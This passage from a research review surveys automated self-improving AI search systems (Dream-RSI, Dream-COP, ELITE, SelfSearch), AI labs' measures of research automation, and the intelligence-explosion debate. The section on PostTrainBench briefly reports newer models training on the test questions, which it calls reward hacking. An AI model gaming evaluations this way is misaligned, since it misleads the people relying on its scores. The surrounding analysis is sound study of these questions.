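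The design would also have to change. The tasks should be hard enough that neither improver reaches a ceiling, and the researchers should choose the target grade before the runs begin. Both outer agents should have the same amount of money to spend, since AIDE₄₇ and the human-built agent may spend different amounts on each of their 50 steps.

Srikanth and colleagues compared AIDE₄₇ as an improver with the human-built agent, which comes from a different line of development. They did not compare it with its own ancestor, AIDE₀. Running AIDE₀ in the outer loop would show whether the five accepted rewrites had made the agent a better improver. That difference is probably larger than the one they looked for, so detecting it would take fewer runs.

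## Dream-RSI: testing strategies on records of past searches

AIDE² judged each new strategy by running a full set of searches with it, which took about two hours per version. Dream-RSI, which Zheng and colleagues at Google and two American universities published in September 2026, tests new strategies on the records of finished searches. Suppose a search revised a scheduling program 11 times and the program's score stopped rising after the fourth revision. A strategy that gives up after two revisions without progress would have stopped after six revisions with the same score, and anyone can work that out from the record without rerunning the search.

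The researchers call this "dreaming". They took the idea from reinforcement learning, where some agents practise inside a model of their surroundings they have built from past experience.

### How the loop works

A run alternates between live searches and replays:

1. The current strategy directs a coding agent through a live search. The system stores every attempt with its code, score and error messages.
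2. A second agent, the improver, studies how the current strategy did on the stored searches and rewrites its code. It does this three times, with feedback after each rewrite.
3. The system replays the current strategy and the three new versions on every stored search.
4. The version with the highest average replay score directs the next live search, which adds another record.

Each record is a tree in which several chains of attempts start from the same root, and each attempt continues the one before it. The strategy decides which chains to extend, whether to start a new one, how many attempts to run at once and when to stop. It can't branch from the middle of a chain, so it has less freedom than a search with a full archive. Unlike an EvoX strategy, it also doesn't choose what kind of change to try.

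In a replay, the strategy makes the same kinds of decisions as in a live search, but the system returns recorded results, so neither the coding agent nor the evaluator has to run. When the strategy extends a chain, the system returns the next stored attempt and its score. When it starts a new chain, the system returns the first attempt of the next stored chain, in the original order. The strategy has access only to what its own choices have revealed.

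In the GPU kernel experiments, a run had nine live searches of up to 110 attempts each. The system replayed each version of the strategy five times on every record, with different settings for how patient it was. This came to 720 replays over nine rounds, which could have taken up to 79,200 attempts as live searches. But the whole run tried only 24 new strategies, because an agent had to write each one.

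The language models, the evaluator and the improver's instructions stay fixed. Zheng and colleagues describe the result as recursive self-improvement of exploration, but it doesn't meet Luo and colleagues' second condition. The improver has more records to read each round, but nothing revises how it works. Like EvoX, the system has one adaptive level with a fixed level above it.

### The replay score

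A good strategy finds good solutions with few attempts and runs many of them in parallel. For a record of $B$ attempts, the replay score is

$$V = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j}(a_j - a_{j-1})(B - n_j)\; -\; \lambda\,\overline{\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)}.$$

The first part measures quality against the number of attempts used. The system runs the strategy at five settings, from least to most patient, and drops any result that another setting matches or beats with no more attempts. When the remaining results are sorted from fewest attempts to most, the $j$-th result used $n_j$ attempts and reached a share $a_j$ of the best score in the record, with $a_0 = 0$.

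Suppose a strategy is tested on a record of six attempts. At a low setting it stops after two attempts with half the best score, and at a higher setting it reaches the best score after four. Each gain in score is multiplied by the number of attempts left in the record, so the first half of the score contributes $0.5 \times (6-2) = 2$ and the second half contributes $0.5 \times (6-4) = 1$. Dividing the sum by six gives 0.5. A strategy that reached the best score in two attempts would get 0.67. A gain that comes only on the sixth attempt adds nothing.

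The second part penalizes working serially. If a replay uses $n$ attempts in $k$ rounds, $k/n$ is 1 when the attempts run one at a time and 0.25 when they run in batches of four. The system averages $k/n$ over the five settings, and $\lambda$ controls the weight of this average.

A live search uses only one setting, which the improver chooses beforehand. A strategy can therefore win the comparison partly because of its results at settings that the live search won't use.

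### The comparison with an unchanged strategy

Zheng and colleagues compared Dream-RSI with a search that kept the same hand-written starting strategy throughout. Both used the same coding agent, evaluator and limit per round, and behaved identically in the first round.

| Task | Unchanged strategy | Dream-RSI |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel for an image-recognition network | | Similar speed with 2.43 times fewer attempts |
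| Kernel for layer normalisation | | Similar speed with 1.79 times fewer attempts |
| Convolution kernel "ConvDiv" | | 2.09 times the performance on a comparable budget |
| Convolution kernel "ConvMax" | | 1.44 times the performance on a comparable budget |
| Sums and differences of numbers | 1.144047 | 1.145427 |
| Circle packing | 2.635983 | 2.635983 |
| Autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.456001 | 1.456375 |
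| Lasso solver, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3,587 ms after 550 calls | 2,931 ms after 317 calls |
| Lasso solver, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2,517 ms after 3,200 calls | 2,351 ms after 1,879 calls |

Seven wins, a tie and a loss are encouraging, but each result compares only one run with one other, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how much repeated runs vary. This matters most for the largest gains, because a single idea can double the speed, and whether a search finds such an idea can vary a lot from run to run. The winning ConvDiv kernel, for example, combines neighbouring results as soon as it has computed them, which avoids writing a huge intermediate table to memory.

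The Lasso results are less consistent than the averages suggest. Zheng and colleagues timed the finished solvers on six datasets that the search had not used. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Dream-RSI's solver was 25 percent faster than its rival on the largest dataset, RCV1, but 13 to 53 percent slower on the other five. RCV1 takes so much longer than the others that it dominates the average. The search ranked candidates by the geometric mean of their runtimes, which weights equal percentage changes equally across datasets. By that measure, Dream-RSI's solver is about 13 percent slower than its rival on the six datasets. The result with Gemini 3.7 Flash is stronger, because that solver was faster on five of the six and about 8 percent faster by geometric mean.

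The savings in calls are a little over 40 percent with both models. But the unchanged strategy used its full allowance in every round, so any sensible rule for stopping early would have saved some calls. A hand-written strategy with such a rule would be a harder baseline to beat. The totals also count only the coding agent's calls, not the work of writing new strategies.

Zheng and colleagues also point out that the 317-call run used 162 times fewer calls than SimpleTES reported on this task. Most of that saving did not come from replay, because the unchanged strategy also produced a solver with a lower average runtime than SimpleTES's, using 93 times fewer calls. SimpleTES ran on a different language model, which may explain much of the difference.

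On the ninth task, the system improved an agent's harness. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 72.5 to 80.9 percent, compared with 79 percent for Meta-Harness, a rival search method. Each harness had two tries at every task, so the gain is 15 more successes in 178 tries, and the lead over Meta-Harness is about three. The search used the same tasks as the final scoring, so luck may account for part of the rise. Zheng and colleagues left out the unchanged strategy here because of its cost, so this result can't show how much replay contributed.

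The researchers tested parts of the method on ConvDiv. Replaying all past searches led to a performance of 1.90, compared with 1.59 when the improver could use only the latest one. The additional records may have produced better strategies, but the first run also used more calls (786, compared with 430). In another test, the researchers condensed the history into written advice for the coding agent, and performance fell both with and without replay. They suggest that the advice narrowed what the agent tried.

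### What a record leaves out

A replay can show only attempts that some earlier strategy made. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026), which describes a system for scientific research, similarly says that testing a different choice when replaying an investigation requires either a recorded continuation or a new run, because "ancestry alone supplies no counterfactual outcomes".

Replaying past searches can favor strategies that give up too early. In the earlier example, the scheduling program is stuck at 60, and another design starts at 40 but could reach 90. If an early strategy gave up on that design after three repairs, its recorded chain ends there. In the replay, a new strategy that would keep repairing the design gains nothing by doing so, while one that drops it immediately saves three attempts and scores higher.

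In a replay, no strategy can exceed the best score in the record. Once a strategy reaches that score, it can be rated higher only by getting there with fewer attempts or in larger batches, which favours efficiency over discovery. A strategy that makes fewer attempts then leaves a smaller record, which covers fewer alternatives in the next round.

On ConvDiv, the number of attempts per round first fell from 110 to 50, then rose again when progress stalled. The replay score may not have caused the rise, because the improver has human-written instructions to raise the patience setting by about 0.1 to 0.2 when live results level off and the replays suggest that more patience would help. The instructions also specify when to widen the search and when to deepen it.

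These instructions run to more than 250 lines and specify much of the strategy in advance. Each batch should mix strong candidates with new or neglected chains, plus at most one failed attempt that looks repairable. The strategy must not abandon a chain because of a single coding error or choose at random. Within this design, the improver mostly adds a way of ranking chains and a set of thresholds. Giving the improver the same instructions without replay scores would show how much of the benefit comes from replay.

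Another problem is that the stored attempts aren't independent of each other. The coding agent has instructions to read every earlier proposal before writing a new one. Suppose eight failed attempts in one chain reveal a trick, and the first attempt in the next chain uses it to set a record. In a replay, a strategy can skip the eight failures, open the second chain and get the record score. In a live search, the agent might never have found the trick without those failures. Replay can therefore make a strategy seem to need fewer attempts than it would in a live search.

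Zheng and colleagues state that a new strategy never has a lower average replay score than the old one. This is true because the system picks the highest scorer from a group that includes the old strategy, but the new strategy could still do worse in the next live search. If all four candidates, including the old strategy, were equally good in practice and differed only in how well they happened to suit the stored trees, the system would still switch to a new one three times out of four. Withholding one record from the improver and using it only to choose between the finished versions would catch some of this overfitting, but it would not help with moves that no record contains.

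Replay is still useful despite these limits, because a strategy is a general rule, such as "keep extending a chain while its score is rising", and a rule learned on short chains can still work on longer ones. The live search then supplies the evidence missing from the records, as long as the new strategy goes beyond what the old ones tried.

### A second group tries the same idea

*Dream-COP* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied replay to five optimisation problems, including the travelling salesman problem and packing rectangles into bins. Its fixed strategy starts six chains of four attempts in each of ten rounds, for a total of 240 attempts. The learned strategies can divide these attempts differently or stop early.

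On the travelling salesman problem, programs found by the fixed strategy produced routes averaging 17.65 percent longer than those of a leading specialised solver over three runs. Learned strategies reduced this to 11.60 percent with about 14 percent fewer attempts. In one rectangle-packing run, a learned strategy went beyond the early records. After two disappointing revisions in its first chain, the search worked on other chains, then returned to the first chain 20 steps into the round. The eighth revision in that chain became the best program of the run, whereas the fixed strategy would have stopped the chain at four revisions.

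Dream-COP also avoids part of the independence problem, because its coding agent sees only the notes from its own chain, not everything the search has tried.

To test whether replay matters, Xu and colleagues ran a version in which the improver read the same history but the system used its strategy without replaying it first. On rectangle packing, this version did about as well as the fixed strategy, while the full system did better. But the full system had four attempts at writing a strategy in each round and the reduced version had only one, so the extra attempts may explain some of the difference.

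They also counted the language model use that went into writing strategies, which the Dream-RSI figures leave out. With a strong penalty on search steps, the rectangle-packing searches averaged 106 attempts instead of 240. Total language model use, including the improver's share, fell by about 24 percent, and the resulting programs still needed slightly fewer bins than those from the fixed strategy.

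EvoX left open whether a strategy learned on one problem helps on another, and Dream-COP offers a first answer. Xu and colleagues took the final strategy from one problem, froze it and used it for a whole search on a different one:

| Strategy learned on | Used on | Fixed strategy | Learned during the search | Transferred and frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | Online bin packing (gap, %) | 2.11 | 1.20 | 1.06 |
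| Online bin packing | Flow-shop scheduling (gap, %) | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.087 |
| Flow-shop scheduling | Travelling salesman (route length) | 9.45 | 8.96 | 8.99 |

Lower numbers are better throughout. The transferred strategies beat the original fixed strategy every time and used 25 to 64 percent fewer attempts. Each comparison was run only once, but if the pattern holds, most of the benefit comes from having a better strategy and little from rewriting it for each problem. A company could then pay to learn a strategy once and use it unchanged in many searches.

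### Improving agents without scoring them

Testing a strategy by replay takes little compute, but the search must still score every candidate when it first produces it. For coding agents, that means running each new version on many programming tasks. Two systems from late 2026 omit this step from the search loop.

In *SelfSearch*, an agent edits its own code after reading records of its predecessors' self-edits, including their reasoning, commands and mistakes. The edited agent then does the next round of editing. The search doesn't run benchmark tasks or rank the agents. It follows two lines of descent for ten generations and takes the last agent from each. People gave each line a general direction. Agents in one line were to build tools for things they couldn't do, and agents in the other were to get better at changing their approach when the evidence went against it.

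This can work because the problems an agent faces when editing itself also arise in ordinary coding. In one case, a record was too long for the agent to read in full, so it wrote a text-search tool. A later version of the agent used that tool to find related tests while fixing a bug in a real project. Another tool, for reading the records of past edits, was never used on the benchmark tasks.

The researchers ran the search with two families of models and tested the final agents on three benchmarks. The two final agents' average score was higher than the starting agent's in all six combinations of model family and benchmark, though one final agent scored slightly below the starting agent on one benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 with DeepSeek's models, for example, the starting agent solved 65.2 percent of the tasks, and the two final agents solved 73.0 and 71.9 percent.

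The DeepSeek search cost $4.03, compared with about $8 for two searches that scored each version on ten tasks. The saving is small in dollars because ten tasks are cheap to run. The evidence that agents become better improvers is also weak. When the original agent did all the editing, the DeepSeek agents solved 83.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks instead of 86.7 percent, a difference of three or four tasks out of 120. The researchers call for tests of how consistent the gains are across independent searches.

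*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compares its system, ELITE, directly with the Darwin and Huxley–Gödel machines. In each generation, an agent examines its own code and proposes seven improvements. It builds each one separately from the same parent, so the results are easy to compare. A language model then reads the seven versions, decides which changes work well together, and combines them into a single new agent. Automatic checks reject any version that doesn't run or breaks the required interfaces, and the old agent then stays in place.

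The table shows results with DeepSeek V4 Flash, averaged over three runs. The two older systems used the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches. ELITE didn't run any of the benchmarks until its search was over.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task runs during search | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 |
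| Huxley–Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 |

ELITE nearly matched the other two on the tasks they had trained on and clearly beat them elsewhere. Several of its creators also built the Huxley–Gödel Machine, so they had little reason to handicap that system. The older systems' large gains on SWE-bench Pro hardly carried over to the other benchmarks, which suggests that they had adapted to the 60 tasks in their search. A further experiment, run only once, supports this reading. When Ren and colleagues replaced the merging step with a test on 30 of those tasks and kept the best of the seven versions, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose to 91.7 percent, but the scores on Verified and Polyglot fell to 70 and 62 percent.

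The name "evaluation-free" is slightly overstated, because the automatic checks are a simple evaluator. Without them, the average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0 percent, below the starting agent's 62.7 percent. The checks establish only that an agent works at all. In the run that Ren and colleagues analysed in detail, two of the five accepted updates made the agent worse, and the loop had no way to detect this.

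The July survey ranks a model's own judgment last among evaluators, yet a system relying on that judgment did very well. This is probably because the model could already identify what makes a good coding agent. One of ELITE's merged changes let the agent read all of a command's output and see whether the command had failed. SelfSearch's agents gained the ability to view part of a file and replace an exact piece of text, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had before them. An experienced programmer would recommend these features without running a benchmark. In the run that Ren and colleagues analysed, the first accepted update took the agent from 60.0 to 81.7 percent, and the next four together added only five points.

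Both methods suit tasks like Dream-RSI's harness experiment, where the goal is to improve an agent. They would be much less useful for the other eight tasks Zheng and colleagues used to test Dream-RSI. A model can't reliably tell from reading a GPU kernel whether it will run in one millisecond or two, so a search for faster kernels still has to measure each one.

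## AI laboratories: who chooses the research direction

For every system described so far, people decided what the search should improve. An AI laboratory constantly makes such decisions, so one can treat it as a search system too. Its candidates are ideas for better models, and its evaluators are benchmarks and researchers' judgment. Its exploration strategy is how it decides which questions to study, which experiments to run and when to give up on an idea. The loop would be recursive in the strict sense if AI made these decisions and each new model made them better than the last. If AI only runs the experiments, people still supply the exploration strategy, however fast the work goes.

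Public information on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from AI companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks may not reflect how much real work AI has taken over, so they are a poor substitute.

### How much of the work AI leads

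In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a prototype R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company examined its internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without a human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

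In August, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

At AL4, the AI "leads" a task in the sense that it decides how to do it, but a person still writes the prompt. Deciding what needs doing belongs to AL5. The index could also rise a long way without any change in who sets the direction. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* puts direction-setting at a single-digit share of the work. If the share is 5 percent, the index could reach 95 percent while people still chose every research question.

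OpenAI's measures have a similar gap. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

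OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens. That is weak evidence about who decides, since deciding to abandon a project can take far fewer tokens than writing its code. More usefully, the company states that people still choose the research goals, pick which ideas and findings to follow up, and have the final word on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system.

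Agents probably make some of the smaller choices themselves because nobody has time to review them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents were working six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. In response, staff have built tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment than on technical expertise.

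### Picking the next experiment

Anthropic gives each new model the same piece of code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speedup. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world training speedups, because they depend on how much the starting code can be improved. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent, but it started from code that experts had already tuned.

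In this task, people fix the goal and the score. A second experiment left more to the agents. Anthropic had a group of them investigate whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. It measured how much they narrowed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

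The company has also tested research judgment more directly, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher was about to take an unproductive detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the researcher or the first model had the better idea. The best model won 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

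That is an improvement of about 17 moments out of 129, on cases picked because the person had chosen badly. In a footnote, Anthropic reports the same test on 127 moments when the person's next move was already strong. There the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. Suppose both figures hold for the same model and a share $p$ of all moments are detours. The model's suggestion then wins in

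$$0.64p + 0.20(1-p)$$

of all cases, which exceeds one half only if $p$ is above 0.68. Unless researchers go wrong about two times in three, letting the model choose every step would make things worse. It could still be useful as a second opinion for someone who is already stuck.

### Two papers their authors rejected

All of these tests have a score or a known ending. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried questions that have neither. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then had the paper's authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

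They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other called for a detector that warns when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and further credit for running experiments.

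The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix one software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. But the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a reject and a strong reject.

Both authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents dropped these ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours and spent the rest of the time on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. One author called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Like greedy search on the scheduling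 program that starts at 40, they discarded promising designs before making the repairs those designs needed.

Each agent could send its draft to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The reviewer raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they never looked for a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues note that the reviewer never saw a good paper, so it might have rejected anything.

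A rerun of the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same failures, but this agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It did find a real dataset, which the first agent had mostly failed to do.

The researchers had also tried to fix the problems seen in early trials by having another model, Claude Fable 5, rewrite the agents' harness. The model showed the same weakness as the agents, giving too much weight to a single run and making broad changes that missed the underlying faults.

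Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to hand in a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. But the verdicts weren't close, and both papers were over the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review. The results also contradicted one of the team's expectations, since nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors they couldn't resolve.

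### Carrying out a plan and changing it

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same weakness in a much larger set of runs. It analysed 1,338 records from PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which an agent has ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small language model by training it further. The paper counts the training method, the source of the data and the sequence of training stages as the agent's strategy, and everything else, such as fixing bugs or adjusting the learning rate, as execution.

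If an agent keeps its first strategy $s_1$ throughout, the distance between its best score $V(\tau)$ and the best possible score $V^*$ has two parts:

$$V^* - V(\tau) = \underbrace{V^* - V^*(s_1)}_{\text{wrong strategy}} + \underbrace{V^*(s_1) - V(\tau)}_{\text{imperfect execution}}$$

where $V^*(s_1)$ is the best score anyone could reach with that strategy. Suppose the best possible score is 80, the first strategy can reach 60 at most, and the agent reaches 55. Perfect tuning would gain 5 points. The other 20 are out of reach until the agent changes strategy.

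Agents changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, or 2.1 percent. The first strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by adjusting all of the model's weights, while OpenAI's Codex usually began with a method that needs less compute and adjusts a small number of parameters.

It is hard to judge how low 2.1 percent is without knowing how often a good researcher would switch in ten hours. The results on AIME 2025, a set of hard mathematics problems, are better evidence that the agents switched too rarely. Final scores there were close to zero, so the agents had good reason to try something else, but even the agent that switched most did so only about 11 percent of the time. Lim and colleagues call the agents reliable at execution, which seems generous because about a third of the recorded runs never started training.

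They then ran experiments with Claude Opus 4.6 to find out what was missing. First they gave the agent a journal, a library of training advice, and a second agent that diagnosed its results. These greatly improved its execution, and it closed 75 percent of the gap between the untrained model and its developer's own finished version, compared with 49 percent without help. The agent adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution but none of the 21 about strategy. In one run it wrote a script for a different training method but never launched it.

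More computing didn't help much either. On AIME 2025, about 14 million extra tokens bought one more correct answer, which could have been luck.

When humans gave advice before training began, the agent chose a different strategy but then stuck to it just as firmly. Advice in the middle of a run worked better. The researchers copied a run at its midpoint, told the copy to switch to a particular method, and compared it with the original over the same remaining time. The copy finished ahead on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it kept its plan every time.

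The researchers made only one such comparison per benchmark, and they chose both when to switch and which new method to use. The experiment therefore shows that a better route existed, but not that switching usually helps. Lim and colleagues also left out three models newer than Opus 4.6, either because the models' results varied widely or because the models trained on the test questions, which is reward hacking. We therefore don't know whether those models change strategy more readily.

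The agents in the shadow evaluations gave up ideas too quickly, and the training agents held on to theirs too long, but both settled early on thin evidence and spent the remaining time refining what they had. In both studies, a second AI system had pointed out the problem and the agent carried on anyway.

A fairly easy remedy may be to take the decision to change strategy away from the language model. In EvoX, a fixed rule detects the stall, and the model only writes the new strategy. A research agent's harness could do the same after several rounds without progress. Lim and colleagues propose a milder remedy, in which the agent must explicitly choose between continuing and switching after every evaluation. This looks too weak given their own result, since the agents they asked to reconsider all carried on. They also suggest training models to make the choice well, using pairs of copied runs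 in which one continues and the other switches.

### Faster research with people still choosing

A laboratory's research can speed up a great deal while people still choose its direction. In August 2026, Anthropic stated in its Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Employees gave much higher estimates of their own output. Among 130 research staff polled in March, the median estimate was about 4 times as much output with Mythos Preview as without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence estimate of about 1.55 times for the labour speed-up.

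More recently, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes around 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

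This doesn't necessarily contradict the August statement. Progress on Anthropic's benchmark index sped up 1.9 times. If AI accounts for four-fifths of the extra 0.9, its contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is short of a doubling. The uncertainty is wide enough that AI's contribution could fall on either side of a doubling, and the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement.

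METR found that the staff used the models mainly as assistants. Progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that these could soon matter more. Summarising the report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

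It is harder to establish whether human direction is now holding the laboratory back. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as saying that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason is that the details could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but outsiders then have to trust METR's judgment on whether human direction is a bottleneck.

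### A lasting bottleneck or the next skill

Simple arithmetic suggests that human direction need not be a tight limit yet. If choosing directions takes a share $d$ of the work and AI makes everything else $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{d + (1-d)/s}.$$

With $d$ at 5 percent and $s$ at 10, research goes about 7 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, it could go at most 20 times as fast. These limits are far above current estimates, so something else probably limits the speed first. Anthropic names human review of code as a candidate, and OpenAI names computing power. The 5 percent share also does not measure the quality of the research direction, and a laboratory gains very little from running 20 times as many experiments on the wrong question.

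The argument that choosing research directions will remain a bottleneck rests on the lack of a score for them. Given a score to raise, Anthropic's agents designed their own experiments and did far better than two researchers. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had a question but no score, and they couldn't tell a dead end from an idea that needed a better test. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the results fit the rest of the evidence on self-improving systems, which do best where the evaluator is strong. Nobody can score a research question when choosing it, because its value may take months to appear.

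Anthropic takes the possibility of a lasting bottleneck seriously but leans toward thinking it won't last. In its essay, it notes that models once failed at explaining jokes and later got good at it, and suggests that "research taste" may improve in the same way. This argument is weak because it picks its examples from the skills that did improve. The rise from 51 to 64 percent in the next-step test is better evidence, though the test concerns decisions within a session, when the problem is already set.

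The essay also argues, more convincingly, that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that breakthroughs like the Transformer, the design behind current language models, are years apart. If so, a laboratory might automate much of AI development without automating research taste. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

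Anthropic has described such a route to investors. Co-founder Tom Brown talks about "compute multipliers" in a video that the company released in November for its stock market flotation (transcribed in Willison, 2026). A multiplier of 4 means that a model which used to need 100 units of computing now needs 25. Brown claims that multipliers compound, so two of this size would cut the 100 units to about 6. He predicts that Claude will eventually find them "entirely by itself". This prediction is part of a sales pitch and comes without evidence. But progress toward his goal can be scored, even if each test is expensive, and a search for multipliers could run for years on one instruction from a person.

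AI is likely to take over different decisions about research direction at very different times. Models will probably learn soon when to drop a stalled training method, because laboratories can test that decision on copies of the same run. Learning which problems a laboratory should work on is much harder, because each example is slow and expensive to produce.

A laboratory could compare how well AI and people choose research projects by letting AI choose some of them, giving those the same resources as the projects people chose, and counting how many of each led to an improvement worth keeping. If 30 percent of the human choices and 20 percent of the AI's succeeded, detecting that difference reliably would take about 290 projects of each kind. That is feasible for small experiments that take a day, but no laboratory will ever have 290 ideas on the scale of the Transformer to compare.

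## Whether such loops can accelerate capability growth

If AI took over every research decision, laboratories would probably progress faster, but the pace wouldn't necessarily keep rising. Each improvement makes AI better at research, but it also uses up one of the easier improvements, so the next one takes more work. Capability growth accelerates only if the first effect is larger than the second. People argued about this for decades with hardly any measurements, and the few estimates that now exist conflict.

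### Good's argument and its missing step

I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpasses every person at all such activities could design a better one. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", in a passage that Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* reprints.

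But the ability to design a better machine doesn't guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, its successor gains 50 points, and each later machine gains half as much as the one before. The scores run 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but none reaches 200. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that the explosion may not follow if returns diminish or part of the loop hits a bottleneck.

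In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what return a mind gets when it reinvests its abilities in improving itself, and he looked for evidence in human evolution. Brains grew several-fold between our ape-like ancestors and modern humans, and the later growth doesn't seem to have added much less ability than the earlier growth. He took this as a sign that the returns to a better mind don't fall off sharply.

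Evolution isn't a loop of the kind Good described, though. Brains improved through natural selection, which didn't become more effective as brains grew. The evidence is about how much ability a better brain gives its owner, not how quickly a more able mind would find the next improvement.

### Chollet's case for linear progress

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, published the best-known attack on the idea that such loops can accelerate capability growth. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argues that general intelligence does not exist, because a brain works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He says the environment, not the brain, is now the bottleneck, and that most human intelligence is stored outside our heads, in our civilisation. According to Mind Matters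 (2018), he expects intelligence to keep advancing at a linear pace, as other fields of science have.

Part of his case rests on the no-free-lunch theorems. A commenter in the forum thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* rightly gives the usual answer, that not all data seem to be equally likely in our universe.

Yudkowsky answers in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. Chollet had mocked the idea that intelligence is a superpower that lets its owner reshape the world. Yudkowsky replies that this describes humans well from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that the civilisation of 2017 would have looked like magic to people in 1517.

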